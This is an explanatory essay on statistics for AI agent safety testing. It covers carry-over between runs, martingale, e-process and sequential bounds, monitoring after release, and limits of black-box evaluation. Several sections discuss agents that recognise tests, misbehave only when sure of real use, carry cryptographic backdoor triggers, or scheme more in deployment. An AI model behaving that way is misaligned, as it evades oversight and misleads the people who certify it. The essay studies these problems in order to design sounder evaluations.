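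This is moderate evidence that something changed. The calculation holds even if some scenarios are much harder than others, because each run was assigned to the first or second half at random. If the tester had finished all the repeats of one scenario before starting the next, a single difficult scenario could have produced all 12 early failures.

The overall rate of 1.5% may not describe the agent at any point in the test. If customers will receive a fresh copy, the early rate of 2.4% is probably a better guide, though the rate in the very first runs would be better still.

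A real trend can also have a cause other than carry-over. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company then approaching collapse. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had memory, because the messages became more numerous and more sensitive. Randomizing the order of the tasks guards against changes in the tasks, but not against an update by the model's provider. Testing a memoryless agent alongside would help to reveal such an update.

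The developer with 10,000 clean runs has no failures to compare. An unchanging safe agent would have no failures in either half of the runs, but neither would an agent that learned in its first few runs to avoid deletions. The developer can instead compare something that varies more, such as how often the agent asks for permission, how many steps it takes or whether it mentions earlier work.

### Fresh copies, reversed order and rest periods

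A more direct check is to run the same scenarios on fresh copies of the agent and on copies that have already been through part of the test, then compare the results. The tester assigns runs to the copies at random.

The tester first has to confirm that the fresh copies match the original. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) does this by comparing what the agent sees in a restored environment with the original record, ignoring details that normally differ, such as timestamps and process numbers. It also uses Fisher's exact test to compare the results of restarted runs with those of the original runs.

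Leftover files alone can have a large effect. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents tasks that another agent had attempted and wrongly declared complete. Success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than from a clean start on one benchmark and 20.6 to 34.9 points lower on another. One agent reviewed the inherited work, ran some tests and submitted it unchanged, although it could do the task from a clean start. The researchers selected failed attempts that looked finished, so ordinary leftovers may matter less. In the developer's test, an agent that finds a cleanup task apparently done might never reach the step where it could delete something.

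Drug researchers face a similar problem in crossover trials, where each patient takes two treatments in turn. They give some patients the treatments in the opposite order and allow a rest period between treatments, called a washout, for the first drug to leave the body. Reversing the order also works for software. In Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment, the first run affected the second in 150 of 200 pairs, but in none when the second run went first.

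Rest periods are less useful for AI agents than for patients. They give delayed operations time to finish and temporary copies of data time to expire, but they don't remove saved notes. Waiting can even increase carry-over through the web, because search engines have more time to find the pages that earlier runs created.

If customers will use an agent that keeps its memory, testing fresh copies shows only how it behaves at the start. The developer can build several memories from realistic work and begin each run from an unchanged copy of one of them. Runs that share a memory will tend to resemble each other, as repeats of a scenario do, so the developer needs many different memories as well as many runs. Richard and colleagues argue that developers can get some of the evidence about such agents only by monitoring and retesting them while they are in use.

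### Why finding no trend does not prove independence

A comparison of early and late runs can easily miss a real change. If the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2% between the first 500 runs and the last 500, Fisher's test has less than a 20% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 2,300 runs in each half.

A check for a trend, however many runs it covers, detects only changes that make one part of the test differ from another. If each failure makes the agent more careful in the next run alone, the runs are dependent, but the failure rate can be the same in both halves of the test. The check can also miss traces left before the test began, perhaps during development, because they can affect every run equally.

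Suppose the agent writes itself a note in its first run and reads it in every later one. There is a 50% chance that the note includes an instruction to ask before deleting anything, in which case the agent never deletes data without permission. Otherwise, it deletes data without permission in 2% of runs. In both cases, the failure rate stays the same from run to run. The developer has about a 50% chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 runs and reporting an upper bound of 0.03%, while the average failure rate across new installations is 1%.

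The developer can detect this only by repeating the whole test from a fresh start. Casheekar and Tangirala recommend treating connected runs as one unit unless the analysis models the connection. If all 10,000 runs share a memory, the developer has only one unit with no deletions, and the formula for independent tests gives an upper bound of 95% on the probability that another series of 10,000 would contain a deletion. Dividing the runs into 20 groups of 500, with a verified reset before each group, lowers the bound to about 14% for a new group of 500. Other bounds remain valid under carry-over without grouping the runs, but they support a narrower claim.

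## Choosing a bound that stays valid when runs depend on earlier runs

The developer's 0.03% bound stays correct even if every run affects the next, but it then describes only the runs in the test, not the agent in general. The exact statement of the bound uses the conditional failure rate, r_t, which is the probability that run t fails given everything that happened before it, including earlier results, the agent's notes and the state of its surroundings. This rate is the same in every run if the agent never changes and the runs are independent, but it can rise and fall if the agent learns, forgets or finds old files. The tester never observes r_t directly.

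### What a clean result bounds

The derivation uses an imaginary score that starts at 1. Each run without a failure divides the score by 1 − r_t, and a failure sets it to 0. If r_t is 20%, the score grows by a factor of 1.25 with probability 0.8 and drops to 0 with probability 0.2, so on average it stays the same. This is true for any r_t below 1, however r_t depends on the past. The score is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value.

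The score is never negative and its average stays at 1, so the probability that it ends at 20 or more is at most 1/20. After n clean runs, the score equals

1 / [(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)],

which is 20 or more when the product in brackets is 0.05 or less. At most 5% of test campaigns can therefore end clean with a product that small.

It remains to turn the product into an average. Among sets of positive numbers with the same average, the product is largest when all the numbers are equal. If the average of the conditional failure rates is R, the product is therefore at most (1 − R)ⁿ. When R is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) or more, the product is at most 0.05, and a clean result then belongs to the 5%. After n clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the average of r_t during the test was below

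1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the same formula as for independent runs, but its derivation doesn't assume that the runs are independent or that the failure rate is constant. It gives a bound of just under 1% after 299 clean runs and 0.03% after 10,000.

The bound now applies more narrowly, as the earlier example of the agent with a note shows. After 10,000 clean runs, the note is almost certainly the one that prevents all deletions, and the conditional failure rate was zero in every run after the first. The 0.03% bound holds for this agent with this note, but the average failure rate across new installations is 1%.

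Repeated scenarios have a similar effect. The earlier agent, which always deletes data in one scenario out of 250, has a conditional failure rate of 0.4% on the first run of a scenario and zero on the 19 repeats if the first run was clean. Over 10,000 clean runs, the average is 0.02%. The bound on this average is again correct, but the rate for a new scenario is still 0.4%. For a claim about new scenarios, the developer can apply the formula to the 500 first runs alone, which gives a bound of 0.6%. The derivation works for any selection of runs, provided the tester decides whether to count each run before seeing its result.

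### Tests with some failures

A similar argument works when some runs fail. Given the past, the expected number of failures in run t is r_t, so the gap between the sum of the conditional rates and the number of failures is also a martingale. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far such a gap can grow. The probability that the average conditional rate exceeds the observed failure fraction by m or more is at most exp(−2nm²). Setting this to 5% gives a margin of

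m = √(ln 20 / 2n),

which is 0.039 for 1,000 runs.

An agent that failed 15 times in 1,000 runs therefore had an average conditional failure rate below 5.4%, with 95% confidence. If the runs were independent with a constant failure rate, the exact bound would be about 2.3%. Most of the difference arises because the inequality adds the same margin however rare the failures are. With no failures in 1,000 runs, it gives a bound of 3.9%, compared with an exact bound of 0.3%. Reducing the margin to 0.03% would take about 17 million runs.

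A sharper bound is available for rare failures. The tester fixes a positive number λ before the test, and after K failures the average conditional rate was below

(λK + 3) / [n(1 − e^(−λ))]

with 95% confidence. With λ = 0.5, 15 failures in 1,000 runs give about 2.7%, so allowing for any kind of dependence costs little. With no failures and a large λ, the formula returns to 3/n.

### Stopping when the results look good

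The Azuma–Hoeffding margin assumes that the tester chose the number of runs in advance. A tester who watches the results may stop when they look good, so the length of the test depends on its outcome. Someone who looks at ordinary data at five equally spaced points, and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. That chance rises with more looks, and a false alarm is certain if they continue forever. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) reports a simulation with 100 looks in which false alarms occurred in 37.6% of studies, compared with 2.2% for a method designed for repeated looks.

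Suppose an agent fails in exactly 1% of runs, and the tester stops as soon as the ordinary 95% upper bound on its failure rate falls below 1%. This can happen after 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two, 773 with three or 913 with four. Each of these results has a probability of just under 5%, but the agent has about a 12% chance of reaching at least one of them.

Abraham Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, avoids this by updating a score, the likelihood ratio, after every run. The tester chooses an unacceptable failure rate, say 1%, and a lower rate to compare it with, say 0.1%. A successful run multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a failure multiplies it by 0.1. The tester rejects the unacceptable rate when the score reaches 20. The table shows the score for an agent whose only failure is in run 201.

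| Runs so far | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 6.1 |
| 201 (failure) | 0.6 |
| 300 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 3.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 |
| 587 | 20.1 |

Without the failure, the score would have reached 20 after 332 runs. A test with a fixed number of runs needs 299, so checking the score after every run requires 33 more here.

If the agent's failure rate is 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. If the rate is higher, the expected multiplier is below 1. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative score that starts at 1 and never rises on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This is because a score that is stopped when it reaches 20 still has an average of at most 1, so it can reach 20 in at most one case in twenty. The same inequality applies to the imaginary score for clean runs, so the developer can also stop at any point in a clean series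 and use the clean-run bound. For the same reason, the sharper bound for rare failures holds whenever the tester stops.

Wald's score is an example of an e-process, a running score that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true, no matter when the tester stops. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses e-processes to certify systems made of several agents. Its hypothesis limits the success rate of each task given all earlier results, so the tasks do not have to be independent.

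A coin toss example shows why the condition on earlier results matters. If the coin lands heads, every task succeeds, and otherwise every task fails. Each task taken alone has a 50% chance of success. But a score that tests whether the success rate is above 50% reaches 20 after eight tasks whenever the coin lands heads, so it gives a certificate half the time instead of 5%. The certificate is correct about the conditional rate, which is 100% after the first success, but wrong about the rate for a fresh toss.

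Wald's test strictly rejects only the hypothesis that r_t was at least 1% in every run, so r_t could still have been below 1% just once. But the same mathematics also shows that there is at most a 5% chance that the score ever reaches 20 while the average of r_t up to that point is 1% or more. The certificate therefore covers the average over the runs so far, as the clean-run bound does.

The choice of comparison rate affects the speed of the test but not its validity. In a simulation by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the average time to a certificate ranged from about 15 tasks with a well-chosen setting to 404 with a poor one. A tester who is unsure which rate to use can average the scores from several, because the average is also an e-process. The tester can also run a separate score against each candidate rate and keep the rates whose scores have stayed below 20. These rates form a confidence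 sequence, a range that remains valid at every look. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) constructs such ranges for benchmark scores, so that an evaluator can stop once the range is narrow enough.

### Audits that choose each test from earlier results

Testers often choose the next test case after seeing the previous answers. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out that such an audit cannot estimate average performance, because the auditor is looking for weaknesses. They test two opposing hypotheses instead.

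The model's hypothesis is that the system has no failure mode, meaning it meets a performance threshold in every group of inputs above a given size (5% of the total in the experiments). The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's search will settle on a group where performance is below the threshold within a set budget of cases. Rejecting the model's hypothesis means the audit has found a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's means the system has passed this particular audit.

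The auditor keeps a score against each hypothesis and stops when either score reaches 20. The probability of a wrong rejection is at most 5%, however the auditor chooses the cases. Testing two hypotheses does not increase this probability, because they cannot both be true. The score against the auditor's hypothesis starts only when the budget runs out. Zhou and colleagues prove that no test with this guarantee has more than a 5% chance of correctly passing a system before then.

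A pass shows that a system is robust in general only if the search would eventually find any failure mode that exists. Zhou and colleagues simulated systems answering 448 science questions, some with a weakness in chemistry. Audits with fixed sampling plans often passed the weak systems. These passes were formally correct for those audits, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence of robustness.

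An auditor that already knew where the weakness was could detect it with 15 to 25 observations. In a second experiment, a language model extracted social information from 81 clinical notes, and its agreement with human annotators ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. Twenty observations can be enough to expose a large weakness, but they provide little information about rare failures, because twenty clean runs still give an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate.

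The method also assumes that scores are independent and identically distributed given the input. The auditor may adapt to the system, but the system's answer to one question must not depend on earlier questions. If an agent remembers the audit, its performance on a group of inputs is no longer a fixed quantity that the auditor can test.

Other methods labelled "anytime-valid" have similar conditions, because the label refers only to when the tester may stop. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, allow any dependence within a block of test items but require complete runs of the benchmark to be independent. They warn that different random seeds do not ensure independence if the runs share a cache or the provider's stored state.

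### How physicists dealt with memory in Bell tests

Physicists faced the same problem in Bell tests, which compare quantum theory with theories in which distant particles cannot influence each other. A source sends the two particles of each pair to separate stations. Each station chooses one of two measurements at random and records one of two results. The test counts how often the results match for three of the four combinations of measurements and differ for the fourth. If each particle's result depends only on what it carried from the source and on the measurement at its own station, the pairs can fit this pattern at most 75% of the time on average. Quantum theory predicts about 85%.

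The standard analysis assumed that the pairs were independent. In *Quantum nonlocality, Bell inequalities and the memory loophole*, Barrett, Collins and colleagues (2002) showed that particles could bias the usual statistic, a sum of four ratios, by leaving information about their measurements and results for later particles to use. This bias disappears as the number of pairs grows. Counting the pairs that follow the pattern avoids the problem, because memory cannot make a given excess more likely than the best strategy without memory does.

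Gill proved a similar result with martingales in *Time, Finite Statistics, and Bell's Fifth Position*. Gill wanted to be safe in a public bet with Luigi Accardi, who claimed that ordinary computers could reproduce the quantum results. In Gill's version, an opponent programs the computers that act as the source and the stations, and may connect them and rewrite their programs between trials. Gill controls only the coin tosses that choose the measurements.

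Whatever happened in earlier trials, the opponent's expected gain in the next one is zero or less. The opponent's total is therefore a supermartingale, a process that never rises on average, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how high it is likely to climb. With 15,000 trials, the opponent's probability of getting a result close to the quantum prediction is below 10⁻³². Gill (2021), in *Comment on "Quantum correlations are weaved by the spinors of the Euclidean primitives"*, reports that experimenters used refined versions of this bound in the four "loophole-free" Bell tests of 2015. According to *Asymptotically optimal data analysis for rejecting local realism* (2011), the original method is valid but conservative, so it extracts less evidence from the data than the best available analysis.

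Physicists running a Bell test need to show only that the recorded trials could not have come from a theory of this kind. They do not have to predict the next trial. The developer has a harder task, because customers care mainly about future runs.

### Why the bound does not cover the next run

The average of r_t over 10,000 runs does not limit its value in run 10,001. An agent that never deletes data during the test and always deletes it afterwards satisfies the bound. Bhardwaj and colleagues built their software to keep a certificate in force once the score reaches its threshold, and confirmed that it did so through 340 consecutive failures. Keeping the certificate is correct, because later failures cannot change the results of the earlier runs, but a customer might easily think it describes the system's current state.

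A claim about the next run needs a further assumption. Li and colleagues can make such a claim about new kinds of failure because the probability they bound never rises. Each new kind of failure observed leaves fewer unseen ones, so the probability of finding another in the next run is no higher than it was at the end of the test. This works because the inputs come from a fixed distribution and the system responds to them in a fixed way. An ordinary failure rate can rise again if the system has a memory or changes its behaviour after release.

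For tasks with several steps, even a correct average success rate for future runs may not be enough. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies how likely an agent is to complete a dangerous task by passing a series of milestones. In one of its examples, every attempt succeeds if a hidden condition is present, and every attempt fails if it is absent. Suppose the condition is present with probability 1%. Each milestone then has a 1% success rate when tested separately. Multiplying the rates suggests that the agent completes a two-milestone task in two attempts with probability 0.01%, but the true probability is 1%. The success rate therefore has to stay below the limit after every possible history, not just on average.

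The bound also depends on what happens after a failure in deployment. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a task with four milestones and ten failed attempts at each in testing. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, their analytic bound gives 97.5% confidence that the probability of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that success rates are no higher in deployment than in testing, which the tests do not check.

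Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much harm remains possible even with a valid certificate. Singh first shows that a likelihood-ratio test like Wald's does not require independent runs. As long as the conditional failure rate stays at or above the unacceptable level throughout the test, the probability of a false certificate stays within its limit.

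Singh then considers a system that produces results with exactly the same probabilities as a good system until it receives a certificate, and afterwards fails at a higher rate, v. Singh attributes this to an attacker, but the mathematics depends only on the behaviour. Let p be the good system's failure rate and H the number of unobserved runs that the certificate permits. If the test certifies a good system with probability at least 1 − γ, the expected number of excess failures is at least

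H(v − p)(1 − γ).

The excess grows in proportion to how long the system is used unobserved. No test can avoid it, because both systems produce the same evidence until the test issues the certificate. A stricter test lowers the expected excess only if it also certifies fewer good systems.

For example, the earlier agent that fails in 0.01% of test runs but 1% of runs in real use has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. If the developer certifies it for a million unobserved runs when it passes, the expected excess is about 3,600 deletions. This average includes the cases where the agent isn't certified, which count as zero. With ten million unobserved runs, the expected excess is about 36,000 deletions.

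### What continued monitoring can guarantee

The excess can grow more slowly if the developer continues to record every outcome after release and permanently withdraws the agent when a score reaches a threshold. Singh analyses a monitor that averages likelihood ratios for many possible failure rates above a reference rate, p₀. If the agent's conditional failure rate never exceeds p₀, the probability of a false alarm is at most α. Over a planned H runs, with H at least 8, the number of failures exceeds what the reference rate would produce by at most

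√[½H(ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀))] + 1.

The limit applies to every possible sequence of results, even if the system can see the monitor's score and respond to it. With a reference rate of 1%, a 5% false-alarm limit and a million runs, there are at most about 4,600 excess failures. With 100 million runs there are at most about 48,000, so the maximum grows only about tenfold when use grows 100-fold.

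The formula is much weaker for rare failures. With a reference rate of 0.01% and a million runs, it allows an excess of about 35,000 deletions, more than three times what a steady 1% failure rate would cause. The monitor usually raises an alarm far sooner. If the agent deletes data in 1% of runs from release, the alarm will almost always come by the third deletion. A long clean record delays the alarm, because the score covers all runs since release. If the agent starts deleting data at the same 1% rate after 100,000 clean runs, the alarm comes at about the thirtieth deletion.

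The guarantee requires averaging over many rates. If a monitor compares a reference rate of 0.1% with a single alternative of 1%, its score tends to fall whenever the true rate is below about 0.39%. An agent that steadily fails in 0.3% of runs, three times the reference rate, could therefore avoid an alarm indefinitely. Singh proves that in such cases the expected excess again grows in proportion to H.

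Even the better monitor cannot undo the deletions that trigger the alarm. It also needs a reliable record of whether each run failed. This may be hard to obtain in real use, although the developer could check a random sample of runs instead.

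## Working out how much error a recognised test can hide

An agent can pass a test because it recognises the test, as some diesel cars did in emissions tests. If the developer's agent does this, the 0.03% bound covers only its failure rate in tests, even if the agent has no memory and all 10,000 runs are independent. Its failure rate in real use may be much higher, depending on how many tests it recognises and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

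### When only a few tests go unrecognised

Let u be the share of test runs that the agent does not recognise. Assume that it behaves in these runs exactly as in real use, where it fails with probability q, and that it never fails in a run it recognises. A test run then shows a failure with probability uq, and n runs are all clean with probability (1 − uq)^n. A clean result excludes values of uq above about 3/n, so with 95% confidence

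q < 3/(nu).

Only the unrecognised runs provide evidence. If u is 5%, the developer has about 500 of them, and the bound is 0.6%. If u is 0.1%, there are about ten, and the bound is 30%. An agent that fails in 2% of real use would pass all 10,000 runs about 82% of the time if u is 0.1%, but only about once in 22,000 campaigns if u is 5%.

More runs help as long as u is above zero, but when u is 0.1%, the developer would need ten million runs to bring the bound back to 0.03%. Raising u from 0.1% to 5% lowers the bound as much as running 50 times as many tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes ways to raise u, such as running the agent inside the software that customers use or continuing real conversations with personal details removed.

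The calculation treats each run as having an independent chance of going unrecognised. But if the clue that reveals the test is part of the scenario, such as an implausible company name, the agent will probably recognise all 20 repeats or none. The developer should then count each of the 500 scenarios only once, which gives a bound of 12% when u is 5%. When u is 0.1%, there is a 61% chance that the agent recognises every scenario, in which case the clean result provides no evidence about real use.

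The value of u can also be lower than the share of tests without an obvious sign that they are tests. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, model a memoryless AI that gains only from misbehaving after release. Each input contains proof that it is a test, proof that it is real use, or neither. If real inputs often contain proof of real use, the lack of such proof suggests a test. The AI's best strategy may then be to misbehave only when it has proof of real use. With this strategy it passes every test, so u is zero even if no test contains proof that it is a test, and more tests would not reveal the misbehaviour.

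If tests usually contain proof and real use rarely does, an input without proof is probably real. The AI may then misbehave whenever proof is missing, and running more tests can catch it. In the simplest version of the model, where the AI cannot distinguish tests from real use, its best strategy with 1,000 tests is to misbehave in about one run in 1,000. It has a 37% chance of passing them all, and if it passes, it would misbehave about ten times in 10,000 uses. Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying such results to real systems that do not fit the model.

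### A general limit on the gap

A more general limit depends only on how different tests are from real use. A hypothetical observer sees everything the agent sees during a run and guesses whether the run is a test. The observer's advantage is the probability of guessing "test" in a test minus the probability of guessing "test" in real use. The distinguishing advantage, A, is the highest advantage any observer could achieve, which statisticians call the total variation distance. If tests and real runs are equally common, the best observer guesses correctly with probability (1 + A)/2.

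If the failure rate is p in tests and q in real use, then

|p − q| ≤ A.

To see why, suppose someone watches the agent and guesses "real use" whenever it fails. This method has an advantage of q − p, which cannot exceed the best observer's.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, derives a similar limit from how much information the agent's observations contain about whether it is in a test. One bit would be enough to determine this with certainty. To guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point, the observations may contain no more than about 0.00007 bits of such information.

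The limit is very strict for rare failures. To turn the 0.03% bound for tests into a 0.1% bound for real use, the developer needs A to be at most 0.07%. Even the best possible observer could then guess correctly at most 50.035% of the time.

The developer can do better by showing that every kind of real input also appears in the tests, with at least u times its real frequency. Each kind of failure then occurs in tests at no less than u times its real rate, so q is at most p/u. This gives the 3/(nu) bound again, without assuming anything about what the agent recognises. With u at 5%, the bound is 0.6% even if A is 95%. But the developer has to know that the tests leave out no kind of real input, including kinds nobody has thought of.

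### Why the advantage is hard to measure

Each detector that testers try gives only a lower limit on A, because a better one may succeed where it fails. Souly and colleagues gave models pairs of transcripts, one from real coding work and one from a simulation of similar work, and asked which was the test. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. If its true accuracy is 62%, A is at least 0.13 for these transcripts. Some of that may reflect differences between the models that produced the transcripts, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real ones.

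A model's own statements are also an unreliable sign of whether it has recognised a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being in a test during safety tests and in ordinary traffic, and warns that a model that never mentions it may still be aware. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the answers from each of six models. Yet a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell test questions from ordinary conversations in all six, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Some of this difference may come from the topic and format of the two sets of prompts.

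Another approach is to sort tasks into categories and compare how common each category is in tests and in real use. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) does this, estimating the advantage as half the sum of the absolute differences in frequency. The estimate misses any difference within a category. If 30% of tasks involve email in both settings, email adds nothing to the estimate, even if every test message comes from an invented company.

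The advantage also grows as the agent sees more inputs. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), a paper on detecting tampering with AI services, proves that the advantage from N independent samples is at most N times the advantage from one. How fast it grows depends on how often the signs appear in test messages and in real ones. Suppose A is 1% for a single message because 1% of test messages contain a sign that never appears in real use. After 100 messages, A is 63%. If the 1% instead comes from a sign that appears in 50.5% of test messages and 49.5% of real ones, A is only about 8% after 100 messages and about 68% after 10,000.

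An agent with no memory between runs can still combine signs of a test within a run, which may contain hundreds of messages, files and tool outputs. A detector's failure on single messages is therefore weak evidence of what the agent could detect by the end of a run.

### Two models with the same test record

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an estimate of a model's risk in real use can be when the tester sees only the model's outputs and has no inputs from real use. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves differently only on certain "trigger" inputs. Triggers make up at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a larger share δ of real ones. The unsafe model does not have to recognise tests. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow and whose owner drives only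 in a snowy region.

The proof has four steps:

1. A single test can distinguish the two models only if its input is a trigger, which has a probability of at most ε.
2. In m independent tests, the probability that no input is a trigger is at least (1 − ε)^m. The two models' test records are then indistinguishable.
3. In real use, the models' average losses differ by at least δL, where L is the extra loss on a trigger input. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the failure rate.
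4. An estimate based on indistinguishable records cannot depend on which model produced them. For at least one of the models, it is off by at least half the difference, or δL/2.

If each model is equally likely to be the one under test, the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint with probability at least (1 − ε)^m/2. Multiplying this by δL/2 shows that, for at least one of the models, the expected error of any estimate is at least

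(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

When mε is at most 1/6, this is at least 5δL/24.

Suppose 2% of real inputs make the developer's agent delete data, but only 0.002% of test inputs do. The chance that 10,000 tests include no such input is again 82%. By Srivastava's formula, any estimate of the failure rate has an expected error of at least 0.41 percentage points, either for this agent or for one that never deletes data. The expected error is in fact at least twice that. When neither agent deletes data in testing, both get the same estimate, so the two errors must add up to at least two percentage points.

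More tests of the same kind reduce this error as long as some of them contain triggers. If triggers make up 0.002% of test inputs, about 150,000 tests are needed for a 95% chance of finding one.

If no test contains a trigger, more tests of the same kind do not help. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with agents that must cross a grid without stepping into lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the layouts in real use do. One agent always avoids the lava, another needs the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes a dangerous shortcut when there are few guardrails. All three behave the same way in the tests, so the results cannot show which agent is safe, or whether an unsafe one is fragile or pursuing another goal.

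### Testers who choose their own inputs

A tester who chooses each input after seeing the previous answers might be able to search for triggers. Srivastava therefore constructs unsafe models in which a random-looking function scatters the triggers across all possible inputs. Whatever input the tester chooses, the probability that it is a trigger is ε, so the chance of finding one in m attempts is at most mε. The expected error in the worst case is at least

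(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This result is much weaker because it contains ε where the earlier one contains δ. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, no more common in real use than in tests. With ε at 0.002% and 10,000 tests, the minimum error is 0.0004 percentage points, about a thousandth of the earlier figure. The theorem therefore shows only that a tester can miss a failure that is also rare in real use, not that a skilled tester would miss an agent that fails in 2% of real use.

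Srivastava uses cryptography to construct triggers that are common in real use but no tester can feasibly find. The model checks each input with a secret function that is practically impossible to reverse without a key. Whoever supplies the inputs in real use has the key and can make every input a trigger. A tester without the key has a negligible chance of producing one, even with a lot of computing power.

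The result relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that nobody has proved. It also fails if the tester can compute the secret function in the forward direction, since the tester could then produce triggers at will. A single recorded input from real use would expose the unsafe model. The result fits a hidden backdoor that someone operates from outside better than it fits a model that has learned to recognise tests.

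### One strategy for every test

The 3/(nu) bound assumes the agent has a separate chance of missing the signs in each test. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers it is being tested. Whether the model is safe can then affect the results only through the strategy it chooses. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, all the tests together can reveal no more about the model's safety than the strategy would.

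Suppose a safe model always behaves well in tests, and an unsafe model has a 90% chance of using the same strategy. If the two are equally likely at the start, it takes one bit of information to settle whether the model is safe, and observing its strategy directly would provide only about 0.05 bits on average. A clean result could favour safety by at most 1.1 to 1. This is the 1/c cap on evidence when a single cause lets every check pass, with c = 0.9 here. Evidence from the model's internal activity might raise this limit because it does not depend only on the model's strategy.

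Kaur does not claim to prove how tight the limit is. The limit also applies only if the model follows the same strategy in all the tests. If the model fails to recognise some tests and behaves in them as it would in real use, those tests provide separate evidence.

Recognition can also make a test look more powerful than it is. Testers may measure how often an attack succeeds against a reference model known to be unsafe. In Kaur's earlier example, the attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against an acceptable one, so a failed attack is nine times as likely with an acceptable model. But if an unsafe model recognises 95% of the attacks as tests and behaves well in those, the attack succeeds against it only 4.5% of the time. A failed attack is then very slight evidence that the model is unsafe.

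### Models that recognise tests but behave the same

These limits describe the worst case, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models behave like the constructed ones. A model may recognise nearly every test without changing its behaviour. Its failure rate in tests is then the same as in real use, provided nothing else differs, and the 0.03% bound holds however small u is.

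Many models may fall somewhere between these extremes. Let k be the failure rate in recognised runs divided by the failure rate in unrecognised ones. The failure rate in tests is then q[u + (1 − u)k], and a clean result gives

q < 3/(n[u + (1 − u)k]).

The table shows this bound for the developer's 10,000 runs.

| Failure rate in recognised runs, relative to unrecognised ones (k) | Bound if 5% of tests go unrecognised | Bound if 0.1% go unrecognised |
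|---|---|---|
| The same (1) | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Half (0.5) | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| A tenth (0.1) | 0.21% | 0.30% |
| A hundredth (0.01) | 0.50% | 2.7% |
| Zero (0) | 0.60% | 30% |

If recognition halves the failure rate, the bound only doubles, even when the agent recognises almost every test. The share of unrecognised tests matters most when recognition nearly eliminates failures.

Evidence is mixed on how much recognising a test changes behaviour. Heidari and colleagues cite one study in which statements about being tested had little effect on behaviour, and another in which reasoning about being tested made covert actions less common. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that altering the internal activity linked to test awareness changed how readily models complied with harmful requests. The size and direction of the change differed between models. Where recognising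 a test makes a model behave worse, k is above 1 and the usual bound is cautious.

The developer could support a value of k near 1 by running the same tasks in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the difference between the two results and requires the same scoring rule for both. The paper shows that an average over both versions cannot reveal this gap, because a model that always shows a behaviour in one version and never in the other has the same average as a model that shows it half the time in both. In the paper's worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and other evidence suggests that the rate is 20 percentage points higher in deployment. The deployment rate would then be 25%, above the 10% limit that the test result appeared to satisfy.

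This comparison may reveal very little about rare failures. If the agent deletes nothing in either version, the developer cannot calculate k. If the agent mistakes the realistic version for real use, the developer doesn't need k, because 10,000 clean runs of that version already give the 0.03% bound. The developer can compare a more common behaviour, such as asking for permission, but then has to assume that recognition affects deletions in a similar way.

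More directly, the developer could change what the agent believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. They could tell it in half of the runs that it is in a test, or alter the internal activity linked to recognition. The developer also needs to know that the method can detect a change in behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work on a model trained to add type hints, which are labels for the kinds of data a program handles, in tests but not in deployment. When researchers shifted its internal activity towards deployment, it added fewer hints.

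If the same method doesn't change the agent's behaviour, that is some evidence that recognition matters little. The evidence is weaker for deletions than for common behaviours, because an agent that almost never deletes data in tests might still show no deletions after a partial shift. A habit that researchers deliberately trained into a model may also be easier to change than one that arose on its own.

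## Measuring how often models recognise tests and what they then change

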